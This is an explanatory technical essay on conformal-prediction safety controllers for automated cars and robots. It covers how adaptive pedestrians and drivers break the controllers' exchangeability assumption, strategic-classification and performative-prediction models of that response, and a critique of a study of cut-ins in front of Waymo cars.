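# Safety controllers that predict other agents, and what happens when those agents adapt

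## How a predictive safety controller works and what its guarantee assumes

A predictive safety controller is a program that steers a machine among other moving agents. It forecasts where those agents will go and restricts the machine's actions so that the machine stays safe if the forecast is roughly right. Engineers build such controllers for self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones. The other agents may be pedestrians, drivers or other machines, and nobody can specify in advance what each one intends. Since 2022, some controllers have come with a statistical guarantee that the machine will keep a required distance from everyone around it in at least, say, 95 runs out of 100. The guarantee is based on the measured errors of earlier forecasts.

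Suppose a car is approaching a crossing while a pedestrian walks toward the curb. The car's software predicts the pedestrian's position over the next few seconds, draws a circle around each predicted position, and plans a path that stays outside the circles. Even if earlier pedestrians ended up inside their circles 90% of the time, that rate may not hold for the next one. The earlier pedestrians were walking near a car that drove differently because it did not yet use the circles to plan its path.

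### The standard design

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design that later work in this area extends or criticizes. The design starts with a forecaster, in this case a neural network that takes the pedestrian's positions so far and predicts a position for each of the next several time steps. The guarantee does not require accurate forecasts, but poor forecasts lead to a large safety margin.

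Next the engineers measure the forecaster's errors on K recorded trajectories that were not used in training. Each error is the distance between the forecast position and the pedestrian's actual position. They sort the K errors and take the ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the safety radius, where α is the failure probability they are willing to accept and the brackets mean "round up". With 99 errors and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest. With only 8 errors, the formula gives the 9th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the radius to infinity because eight errors are too few to support a 90% guarantee.

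This recipe is conformal prediction, a method that uses past forecast errors to draw a region containing the true outcome with a chosen probability. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof in a few lines. If the new pedestrian's error and the 99 old ones all come from the same process, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or rely on a theory of how people walk. The share of cases in which the true position falls inside the region is called the coverage, and its target is 1 − α.

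The planner then uses this radius in model predictive control. At every time step, the controller computes the sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the next few seconds that best meets its objective, subject to a list of constraints. It carries out only the first command, then measures everything again and repeats the process. One constraint is that the car must stay at least d + r away from the pedestrian's forecast position, where d is the separation the engineers require and r is the safety radius. If the pedestrian is within r of the forecast, the car is at least d away from the pedestrian, by the triangle inequality.

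Each radius covers only one time step. Over T steps, the chance that at least one goes wrong can be as large as the sum of their separate chances. Lindemann and colleagues therefore compute each radius with α/T in place of α, which pushes it far into the tail of the calibration errors. They tested the design in a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians, using α = 0.05 over 30 steps and 1,500 calibration trajectories. By their formula, each radius was the 1,499th smallest error, or the second largest. To keep the planner running, they used the smallest of the radii computed for different moments of the drive and added some slack to the distance constraint. The car broke its required distance in 1 run out of 100, while the theoretical limit was 5.

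### What the guarantee rests on

The theorem behind that test states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the car keeps its required distance at every step up to T. It has three main conditions:

1. The planner finds a path that satisfies its constraints at every step.
2. The calibration trajectories come from the same distribution as the trajectories the car will meet.
3. The car's own commands and path do not change that distribution.

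The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that past and future cases come from the same process, so their order carries no information. If the 100 errors were shuffled, nobody could pick out the new one. Data that drift over time can break this assumption, even if no agent reacts to anything. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) ran the ordinary method on records of electricity usage in Australia, and coverage dropped far below its 90% target over a substantial stretch of time.

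With pedestrians, the car itself can cause the third condition to fail. Lindemann and colleagues argue that the condition approximately holds, because a car that drives conservatively follows a socially acceptable path, which doesn't change what pedestrians do. They concede in a closing remark that they ignore the possibility that it might, for instance when a robot gets too close to someone. In their experiment, the pedestrians in all 100 test runs followed trajectories collected beforehand, so they couldn't react to the car. The single violation in those runs is good evidence that the arithmetic works if pedestrians move independently of the car, but it doesn't show whether they do.

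In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) explicitly make the same assumption, that the distribution of the other agents' trajectories is independent of the controlled system, and defend it at more length. Their safety filter is a second network that changes an existing controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the system out of the conformal regions. Besides the point about socially acceptable driving, they correctly note that a small shift in behavior reduces coverage only slightly. To test whether closeness changed behavior in ways the forecaster missed, they sorted test trajectories by how close the agents came to one another (under 1.5 m, up to 2.5 m, up to 3.5 m, and farther) and compared the forecast errors in the four groups. If it did, the error histograms should differ. The histograms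 for the three closer groups were nearly identical. The one for the most distant group looked somewhat different, which they attribute to the group's small size.

That check is weaker than it seems. The assumption is about a change of controller, but the check only compares close encounters with distant ones from a single round of data collection. The group that differs is also the one with the least interaction, so the histograms would also fit a case where agents near each other all react and agents far apart do not. The experiment's outcome supports the paper better. The simulated agents in the final runs could react to the filtered controller, and the filter still cut collisions from 49 to 10 in 1,000 runs with four other agents, close to the 1% the paper had allowed. However, those agents all ran one navigation policy, which its designers had trained to mimic polite walkers.

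*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a later survey by some of the same researchers, repeats the expectation that conservative margins will keep the interaction small and that the guarantee will not degrade dramatically. The disagreement is therefore about whether people change their behavior in response to a car's cautious driving.

### The circular dependency

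Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, argue that adding a safety margin can make the data used to compute it outdated. In their account, engineers collect the first calibration data with a controller that has no margin. They then compute a margin and add it, which changes how the car drives. The other agents respond to the changed car, so the data no longer describe their behavior. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift, meaning a change in others' behavior caused by a change in the controller. On this account, a wider margin makes things worse in one respect, because the car then drives less like the one people were walking near when the data were collected. Huang and colleagues object to the standard design for a different reason. Its calibration data came from simulations that contained only humans, and people adjust to a robot differently from how they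 adjust to each other.

The radius shapes the car's plan, and the plan affects what the pedestrian does. The pedestrian's behavior determines the size of the forecast errors, which determine what the radius should have been. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop a chicken-and-egg problem. In its example, data on a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with the case in which the car accelerates. Collecting new data does not by itself break the loop, because the new data give a new radius, which gives a new plan.

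The same researchers measured how severe this problem can be by simulating a car driving past a pedestrian for 50 time steps. The pedestrian walks at a steady pace but also moves away from the car, more strongly as it gets closer. The forecaster doesn't model this avoidance. The researchers computed one radius from runs without interaction, about 0.54 in the simulation's units, and kept it fixed while the car drove. Coverage fell to near zero, against a target of 90%. Methods that adjust the radius for the pedestrian's response settled at a radius of about 0.78 and kept coverage at the target.

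This result is limited because the researchers deliberately made the forecaster wrong in the respect that matters, and because the pedestrian in this model leaves the predicted region when repelled by the car, while other unexpected movements would be more dangerous. In their other case study, with one controlled quadcopter among five others, every method they tried, including the fixed radius, kept a safe distance in 100% of runs. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters having trained together with the same aim of avoiding collisions, so that changing one member's controller hardly disturbed the rest. The standard assumption can therefore hold well enough in practice, as it did among these agents, which had learned to expect a careful neighbor, but nothing guarantees that pedestrians at a crosswalk have learned to expect the same of a car.

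### Best response, distribution map, equilibrium

An agent's best response is the action that serves it best given what the others do. For example, a pedestrian in a hurry does best to step out if the car brakes early for anyone near the curb, and to wait if it does not brake.

People adapt less when adapting is harder. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) works through a simple case from the study of classifiers whose subjects adapt to them. A person starts at x and can move to x′. The gain is θ·x′, where θ is the direction the deployed rule rewards, and the penalty for moving is c‖x′ − x‖². Setting the derivative of the gain minus the penalty to zero gives x′ = x + θ/(2c), so doubling c halves the distance moved. A pedestrian can change pace with almost no effort, unlike a loaded truck.

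The distribution map D(θ) assigns to each deployed model or controller θ the behavior it brings about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the map for predictions that alter what they predict. For the car, θ can be as simple as the safety radius r, and D(r) is then the distribution of pedestrian trajectories around a car that drives with that radius. The standard design assumes that D(r) is the same for every r.

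In an equilibrium, each party is already doing its best given what the others do, so nobody has a reason to change alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this idea to performatively stable models, which are the best fit to the behavior their own deployment causes. Whoever deployed such a model has no incentive to pick another. Binny and Dixit look for the counterpart in control, a radius that stays the same when it is recalibrated on the behavior that driving with it produces. This condition requires only consistency, so the radius can still leave everyone worse off than another choice would. Perdomo and colleagues make the corresponding point about models, that a performatively stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss once the behavior it causes is counted.

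### A worked example

Suppose engineers record forecast errors along a pedestrian's line of walking around a car with no margin, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the 90% radius is 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 m. When the engineers deploy this radius as a margin, the car gives people more room. Some pedestrians then cross early, while others hesitate because they are unsure what the car is doing, and the standard deviation of the errors rises to 0.7 m. The same 0.82 m is now only 1.17 standard deviations, so coverage falls to about 76%. Nearly one pedestrian in four now leaves the circle instead of the planned one in ten, although the coverage calculated from the original recordings is still 90%.

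A miss removes the reason for believing the safety claim, but the claim may still be true. For example, a pedestrian who turns back to the sidewalk also leaves the circle, and no collision results.

Recomputing the radius from the new errors gives 1.645 × 0.7 = 1.15 m, but pedestrians would respond differently to a car with that radius, so the errors would change again. Suppose the standard deviation grows linearly with the radius, from 0.5 m at radius zero to 0.7 m at 0.82 m. At 1.15 m it would be 0.78 m, and coverage would be 86%, better than before but still below the target. The equilibrium radius in this model satisfies r = 1.645 × (0.5 + 0.243r), which gives r = 1.37 m, two thirds larger than the radius the original data supported. With real pedestrians the relationship may not be linear, and the engineers would not know the slope.

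### How much coverage a shift can cost

There is a general limit to the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if engineers calibrate on the old behavior and the car then meets the new behavior,

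coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(new, old).

The proof starts from the old behavior, under which the pedestrian ends up inside the circle with probability at least 1 − α. Moving to the new behavior can change that probability by at most the total variation distance between the two behaviors, so the new probability is at least 1 − α minus that distance.

The total variation distance between the two normal distributions in the example is 0.16, so the bound guarantees at least 74% coverage. Actual coverage was 76%. The bound is not always this close. If the spread stays at 0.5 m but every pedestrian walks half a meter further than forecast, coverage falls to 74%. The total variation distance is then 0.38, so the bound guarantees only 52%.

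Barber and colleagues show that some of the lost coverage can be recovered by measuring the distance between the two distributions of forecast errors instead of the distributions of the full data. Discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart, so this distance is never larger and is often much smaller. In the half-meter case, keeping only the size of each error and dropping its direction reduces the distance to 0.21 and raises the guaranteed coverage to 69%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. This distance compares the distributions only on events of the form "the error is below some threshold", the only kind that coverage depends on, and it is often much smaller than total variation. For the error sizes in the two examples here,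 the two distances are equal because the density curves cross only once.

The bound is hard to use in practice because it depends on the distance between how pedestrians behave now and how they will behave once they are used to the car. Before deployment, that distance is no easier to observe than the lost coverage itself. The bound also becomes uninformative when the distance is large, which is when a guarantee is most needed. In the car–pedestrian simulation of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, coverage was near zero against a 90% target, which means that the distance was about 0.9 or more, too large for the bound to guarantee any coverage.

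### Too little margin, too much margin, and the right margin

In the example, the car's margin is too small because people became harder to predict and the old radius no longer contained them. Most of the repair methods address this failure, usually by recalibrating or by widening the radius in advance.

Adaptation can also make pedestrians easier to predict. If they learn to stand still until the car has passed, the old radius is wider than it needs to be. The standard design already tends to make the radius too wide because of the α/T correction. In a test over 20 time steps in the survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, that correction produced 99.4% coverage against a target of 95%. When enough people are nearby, the circles block every path the car could take.

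Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes needless maneuvers. The paper argues that problems appear long before the robot stops completely, as when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection. It cites one study in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55. The theorem requires the planner to find a permitted path at every step, so the guarantee no longer applies once the circles block every path. Two cars that both run such a controller can also end up waiting for each other.

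*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that even a robot with perfect knowledge of everyone's trajectory would still freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that does not expect this takes a long detour or finds no path at all. Assuming that others do not react therefore leads a controller to miss danger when people's reactions make them harder to predict, and to keep the car stopped when they would have stepped aside.

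A car can also fail with exactly the right margin. The engineers may have found the consistent radius, with pedestrians staying inside their circles 90% of the time as planned and the car never touching anyone. But the pedestrians may also have learned that the car always gives way, and so step out whenever they like. The calibration data would not reveal this problem, because forecasts of people who reliably step out in front of the car can be very accurate.

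## Estimating how strongly other agents will respond

The worked example used a made-up slope, with the standard deviation of pedestrians' errors growing by 0.243 m for every meter of safety radius. Engineers vouching for a real car need a measured or at least a reasoned value, because it determines how far the guarantee will drift after deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to learn how behavior depends on a deployed system: assume a mathematical model of the response, or deploy several versions and record how people respond to each. Modeling can be done without road tests, but it requires a theory of what people want and what they will give up to get it. Deploying several versions avoids the need for that theory, but it takes time and exposes people to settings that may turn out badly.

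### Predicting a response from incentives

Most of the theory comes from strategic classification, which studies classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. For example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office could use it to choose students. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out that parents who know this can buy books nobody reads.

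One model of the problem is a game with two moves. The designer publishes a classifier f, and then a person with features x picks new features x′ to maximize f(x′) − c(x, x′), the value of the decision minus the cost of changing. A designer who knows the cost function can work out everyone's best response to any classifier and choose the one that will be most accurate after people respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other replies. Recent work such as *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) keeps the same order of moves.

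For a car, the published rule is the way it drives, the features are what its sensors pick up (position, speed, heading), and the cost is the time, effort and risk of moving differently. Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy against the original features because buying books doesn't change the child's ability. The analogy is imperfect because a pedestrian who edges toward the curb to make the car stop does then cross, so the outcome changes along with the features. The cost model can still indicate which behaviors will shift and roughly how far.

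The designer's cost function doesn't have to be exact. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network using a cost function that was only roughly right, and the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming. However, with general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn from examples once subjects respond, even with simple costs. Engineers who tune a single number, such as a safety radius, mostly avoid these difficulties because they aren't searching over all possible rules.

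### Gradual rewards

In the squared-cost example from Mahrous and Di Pietro, a person moves by θ/(2c), where θ is the reward per unit of movement and c scales the cost. Because the cost grows with the square of the distance moved, a very small step has almost no cost, so everyone moves at least a little. With θ = 1, a person with c = 1 moves 0.5 units and a person with c = 5 moves 0.1.

Sensitivity is how far behavior shifts per unit of change in the controller. If everyone has the same c, raising θ by one unit shifts the whole population by 1/(2c). The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one into the other, so the sensitivity measured this way, written ε, is exactly 1/(2c). A smaller c makes adapting easier, so ε is larger.

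Mahrous and Di Pietro use the same constant for L, the sensitivity measured by total variation. This isn't valid in general, because total variation also depends on how spread out the population is. Suppose a group of pedestrians shifts by 10 cm. If their positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.04. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, the distance is 0.68. So an engineer can't calculate L from the cost of moving alone.

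*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports field evidence that cost models of this kind work on real people. In the experiment, an app tracked how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones and paid them to change particular habits. The researchers used the responses to estimate a quadratic cost of changing each habit. They then offered rewards to people whose phone use looked like, for example, that of a high earner. Disclosing the formula cut the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for rules that took the estimated costs into account.

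Asking people how costly it would be to change their behavior is cheaper than paying them to change it and measuring the response, but it works less well. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares the two methods. In the experiment, making extra calls was about 14 times as costly as sending extra texts, so the same incentive changes calling a fourteenth as much as texting. Answers to hypothetical questions implied a ratio of only 1.4. According to the researchers' model, a rule built on the survey costs would recover about four fifths of the accuracy that the experimental costs recover when predicting income, but the survey costs didn't help at all when predicting intelligence. Pedestrians are unlikely to be better at saying how much a cautious car would change the way they cross a street.

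### Yes-or-no decisions

In many decisions, an agent benefits from changing its score only if it reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent gains 1 from acceptance and 0 from rejection, and loses 2 for each unit it changes its score. An agent less than 0.5 below the threshold gains by moving up to it and has no reason to go further. An agent more than 0.5 below stays put, because it would lose more by moving than it would gain from acceptance.

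In an example with 1,000 applicants, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the 500 applicants who score at least 5 are qualified. With the threshold at 5, the 50 applicants between 4.5 and 5 raise their scores to 5, and the rule wrongly accepts them. If the designer raises the threshold to 5.5, unqualified applicants would have to raise their scores by more than 0.5, so none of them do. The qualified applicants between 5 and 5.5 do raise theirs, and all 1,000 decisions are correct again. But the old rule accepted these 50 qualified applicants without any change in their scores, and having to raise them now reduces their payoff by 0.5 on average.

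In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.05 per qualified person. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any threshold that is more accurate than the one the designer would choose if nobody adapted also imposes a higher burden. The designer can choose a threshold between that one and the most accurate one, giving up some accuracy to keep the burden lower.

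On a street, the burden can be a physical risk. Suppose a car stops for anyone within 1 m of the curb, and pedestrians will move up to 0.5 m to make it stop. People standing 1.5 m back step forward to 1 m, and the car stops for many who were not about to cross. Moving the threshold to 0.5 m removes these false stops, but people who used to wait at 0.9 m must now stand 0.5 m from traffic to make the car stop.

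The repair also depends on every applicant facing the same cost. If half of them face a cost of only 1 per unit, they will move a full unit. A threshold of 5.5 then admits some unqualified applicants, and a threshold of 6 excludes some qualified applicants with higher costs.

### Why a braking threshold can make behavior jump

A rule of the form "brake if predicted risk exceeds τ" gives the pedestrian either the full benefit of braking or none. A person who needs to move 0.49 units to trigger the braking moves the full distance, while a person who needs to move 0.51 units doesn't move at all. A small change in τ therefore makes people near that cutoff switch between moving and staying put. If many people are in the same position, such as a crowd waiting at a painted line, a minor software update could make them all switch together.

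The two measures of sensitivity give very different results in the example of the 1,000 applicants, where 50 people end up bunched at a score of exactly 5. If the threshold rises to 5.01, they move to 5.01. Hardly anyone has moved far, so the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.001 and ε is 0.1. But the probability of a score of exactly 5 has dropped from 5% to zero, so the total variation distance is at least 0.05. The same would be true for an even smaller change in the threshold, so no finite L exists. Because the bound on lost coverage in the previous section uses total variation, an engineer could not make it small by changing the rule in small steps.

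Thresholds have milder effects when people can't choose which side of them to fall on. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example, a bank's applicants have fixed credit scores, but getting a loan changes their chance of repaying by λ. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants for whom the bank's decision changes, so L is at most λB, where B is the highest density of applicants at any score. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) likewise relates sensitivity to the strength of the effect and the share of people affected by a unit change. For the car, suppose 4% of encounters have a predicted risk between 0.20 and 0.21, and braking changes what the pedestrian does in half of those. Raising τ from 0.20 to 0.21 then changes pedestrian behavior in 2% of encounters.

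A designer can also make the rule gradual. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to classifiers that accept with a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the car slows in proportion to the predicted risk, and a pedestrian values half the slowing half as much. If the full reward builds up over a range wider than 0.5 units, a pedestrian gains less from each unit of movement than the 2 they lose by making it, so nobody moves. However, the car then responds only partially to some people who are about to cross.

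### People who respond imperfectly

If everyone computed a best response, scores should pile up at every important threshold, with a gap just below. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in earlier studies and mostly didn't find it. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps, but teachers had caused them by raising marks that fell just short of a cutoff, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. In the Kenyan experiment, people who saw the formula tended to move in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, while people who didn't see it often moved the wrong way.

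In the exam case, jumps appeared where teachers knew the threshold exactly and had full control over the score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that the standard model assumes such knowledge, and studies subjects who must instead estimate an unpublished rule from examples. Pedestrians are in that position because they aren't told the threshold at which an automated car brakes. A driver who meets the same automated cars every day might come closer to knowing the threshold, as the teachers did.

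As a replacement, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response. Each person sees the threshold as θ plus a personal error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and responds perfectly to that mistaken threshold. Some people overshoot and others fall short, which smooths out the pile and the gap. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that L is at most 1/(2σ). With σ = 0.5, moving the threshold by 0.1 shifts the distribution by at most 0.1 in total variation. With σ = 0.05, the bound is ten times as large, and as σ approaches zero, the jumps return.

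An engineer can estimate σ in this model without deploying anything, by asking people where they think the threshold is, though the Kenyan survey is a reason to treat their answers with care. The model also corrects a bias toward setting the threshold too high. Under mild assumptions, a designer who assumes perfect best response will choose a threshold at least as high as under any model in a broad class of plausible response models, and so will tend to burden honest people more than necessary. The model still leaves out learning, since people's errors don't shrink as they gain experience.

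### Who adapts to whom

In the standard game, the designer moves first and the subjects respond immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that the order depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their messages to it, and the designer leads. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages weekly, a sensible spammer anticipates how the filter will react, and the spammers lead. The paper cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger surge pricing and logged back on once fares had risen.

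Letting the other agents lead can be better for both sides. In one of their examples, a company fits a linear regression to people who can shift their features by up to 2 units. When the company leads, people shift by the full 2 units. The company's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is 0.40 and the people gain 0.40 (taking the true coefficients to have length 1). When the people lead, they shift by only 1 unit, because shifting further would make the retrained model give those features less weight. The company's loss drops to 0.25 and the people's gain rises to 0.50. These results assume that one side adapts much faster than the other and that people learn well enough to do about as well, on average over time, as the best fixed choice would have done.

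Whether the car or the pedestrian leads depends on the timescale. The manufacturer may update the driving software every few months, while local pedestrians get used to a new version within weeks, so the manufacturer leads across releases. Within a single encounter, the car replans several times a second, so a pedestrian who steps out and keeps walking has committed first and the car has to react. An estimate of sensitivity based on software releases describes how pedestrians adapt over weeks, and may miss how a pedestrian can affect a car that adjusts its margin during the encounter.

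### Measuring the response

Incentives give a rough forecast of the response, and a trial can replace it with a measurement:

1. Deploy the controller with one setting and wait until behavior stops changing.
2. Record the forecast errors.
3. Change the setting, wait again and record the new errors.
4. Divide the shift in the errors by the change in the setting.

Suppose the engineers raise the radius from 0.8 m to 1.0 m, and the 90th-percentile error rises from 0.80 m to 0.90 m. The slope is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. The car gives people 20 cm more room, but 10 cm of that only covers the extra error the wider margin caused.

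This slope is the useful one for setting a 90% radius, but it is neither ε nor L. To estimate ε, the engineers can take two equally large samples of errors, sort each one, pair the errors in order, and divide the average gap within pairs by 0.2. If the signed errors in the example are normal with mean zero, ε is about 0.24 for the error sizes, and L, calculated from the total variation distance, is about 0.28 per meter. A value of L is meaningless without its unit, because L would be 0.0028 if the engineers measured the radius in centimeters.

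Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe a way to combine the two approaches, which is to assume the form of the response, such as the squared-cost model, and estimate its one unknown parameter, the strength, from several deployments. This needs much less data than measuring the response without a model. But if the form is wrong, for example because outcomes change as well as features, more data will not remove the error.

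### What spoils the estimate

People may still be adapting when the engineers stop measuring. If behavior has completed only 40% of its change, the 90th-percentile error will have reached 0.84 m, and the slope will appear to be 0.2. Engineers can plot the error each week until it levels off, then return to the first setting to see whether the old behavior returns. The basic framework of *Performative Prediction* assumes that it does, because the distribution map depends only on the current setting. If people remember that the car drives timidly, their response also depends on the car's history, and no single slope describes it.

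Weather, seasons and roadworks also change how people walk, and a before-and-after comparison would count their effects as a response to the car. Björkegren and colleagues dealt with this by assigning incentives at random and including control weeks without incentives. A manufacturer could assign settings to districts at random. It should not use both settings in the same streets, because pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart will respond to the average of the two. The errors around both groups of cars would then be similar, and the estimated slope would be near zero however strongly people were responding.

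Small samples give imprecise estimates of the slope, because a 90th percentile depends on relatively few large errors. With 100 independent encounters at each setting and normal errors as above, the standard error of the slope is about 0.53, larger than the slope itself. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,800 encounters per setting. Estimates of ε and L are also biased, because two finite samples always differ somewhat even if no agent has responded. Comparing two random halves of the data from one setting shows how large that spurious difference is.

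A wider gap between the settings reduces the noise, but the slope then averages over a range in which the response may vary. Sensitivity is formally defined as a bound over all pairs of settings, so the estimate of 0.24 from one pair can show that ε is at least about that large, but ε could be larger. The percentile slope also describes only the range in which the engineers measured it. A slope of 0.5 between 0.8 and 1.0 m does not rule out a jump at 1.1 m, where the car might become so hesitant that pedestrians stop waiting for it. A third setting would help to detect such a jump, and engineers who plan to use a radius of 1.2 m should measure there before relying on the slope.

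## How drivers respond to cautious automated cars

Few studies on real roads deliberately change settings, as the trial described above did. Most researchers instead compare how people drive around automated cars with how they drive around human-driven ones. They find differences, but some of these would improve a predictive safety controller's forecasts.

### The crossing as a game of chicken

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), by the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball, models a street crossing as a game of chicken in which the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, and the worst outcome is that neither yields. In a shorter account for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians usually give way today even when they have the right of way. They have far more to lose in a collision, and the driver might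 be drunk or distracted. An automated car removes most of that doubt, so a pedestrian who leaves it enough room to brake can step out and expect it to stop.

Suppose crossing first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −1,000. If 1 driver in 100 fails to stop, stepping out is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the pedestrian waits. If only 1 car in 100,000 fails to stop, stepping out is worth about 0.99, so the pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian switches from waiting to crossing at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. In this model, making the car safer leads more people to step out in front of it.

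Millard-Ball expects cyclists to ride in front of automated cars for the same reason, and automated cars to cut in front of one another. The argument is a thought experiment that assumes people know how reliably the car yields. There are many experiments with pedestrians, but Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, note that most use pre-recorded cars that do not react to the person. Such experiments can't show whether people learn to take advantage of a car that yields. Data on human drivers around real automated cars are easier to get, because the cars record the traffic around them.

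### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used software to search for cut-ins in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings from the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo. In 25,906 recordings from highways and main roads, they found 706 cases in which a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of the Waymo car, and 3,172 in which a human driver cut in ahead of another human-driven vehicle within 75 m of the Waymo car. For each case, they measured the gap at the moment of entry, from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind it.

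The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human-driven vehicles. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸), but the two groups overlap heavily. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be smaller only about 57% of the time. The Waymo cases came from faster traffic, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. The medians were then 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

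| Gap at entry | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Drivers who cut in left a gap of less than 10 m in 68.0% of cases in front of the Waymo car, compared with 51.8% in front of other cars. But gaps under 5 m were more than a third less common in front of the Waymo car. The gaps in front of it cluster in the middle of the range, which makes them easier to predict. A safety radius calibrated on human traffic might therefore still contain enough of these cut-ins, even though the typical driver left 2 m less.

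Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars add a buffer of at least 2 m, equal to the difference between the medians. A difference between medians is a poor basis for a margin that has to cover rare cases. A longer gap in front of the car would also give other drivers more room to cut in.

### Was the gap closing?

The paper partly attributes the smaller gaps to exploitation, meaning that drivers cut in close because they expect the Waymo car to give way. As evidence, it cites a higher closing speed, since the median car cutting in was 6.90 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.83 km/h when the car behind was human-driven. This is a mistake, because the car cutting in is in front, so its higher speed widens the gap, by about 1.9 m every second at the Waymo median. The paper also reports that the distance was not shrinking at entry in 91.4% of the Waymo cases.

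A simpler explanation is that the Waymo cars drove more slowly than the traffic around them, so other drivers overtook them and moved back in. A driver pulling away can safely accept a smaller gap. The check on speed doesn't rule this out, because it matches the speed of the car behind, not the difference in speed between the two cars. At the median speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo car would grow to the size of the other gap in about 2.3 seconds.

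Some cut-ins were still dangerous. In one that the paper replays in detail, a driver entered 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo car and then braked. The gap shrank to 5.0 m, which left the cars 1.1 seconds from a collision at their current speeds. The Waymo car slowed down and the danger passed. The Waymo car was already closing at 3 m/s when the other driver entered, which was true of fewer than one case in ten, although the paper calls this case representative.

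There are reasons to doubt the measurements. The median lane change lasted 0.60 seconds, barely above the 0.5-second minimum that the software accepts, while the replayed one took 2.5 seconds. The median for the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m, which is larger than the median gap at entry, even though the smallest distance in a lane change can't exceed its gap at entry. Measured by smallest distance, the two groups differ by 1.1 m instead of 2 m. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset for *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, and they present their work as a demonstration of method because of inaccuracies in the data.

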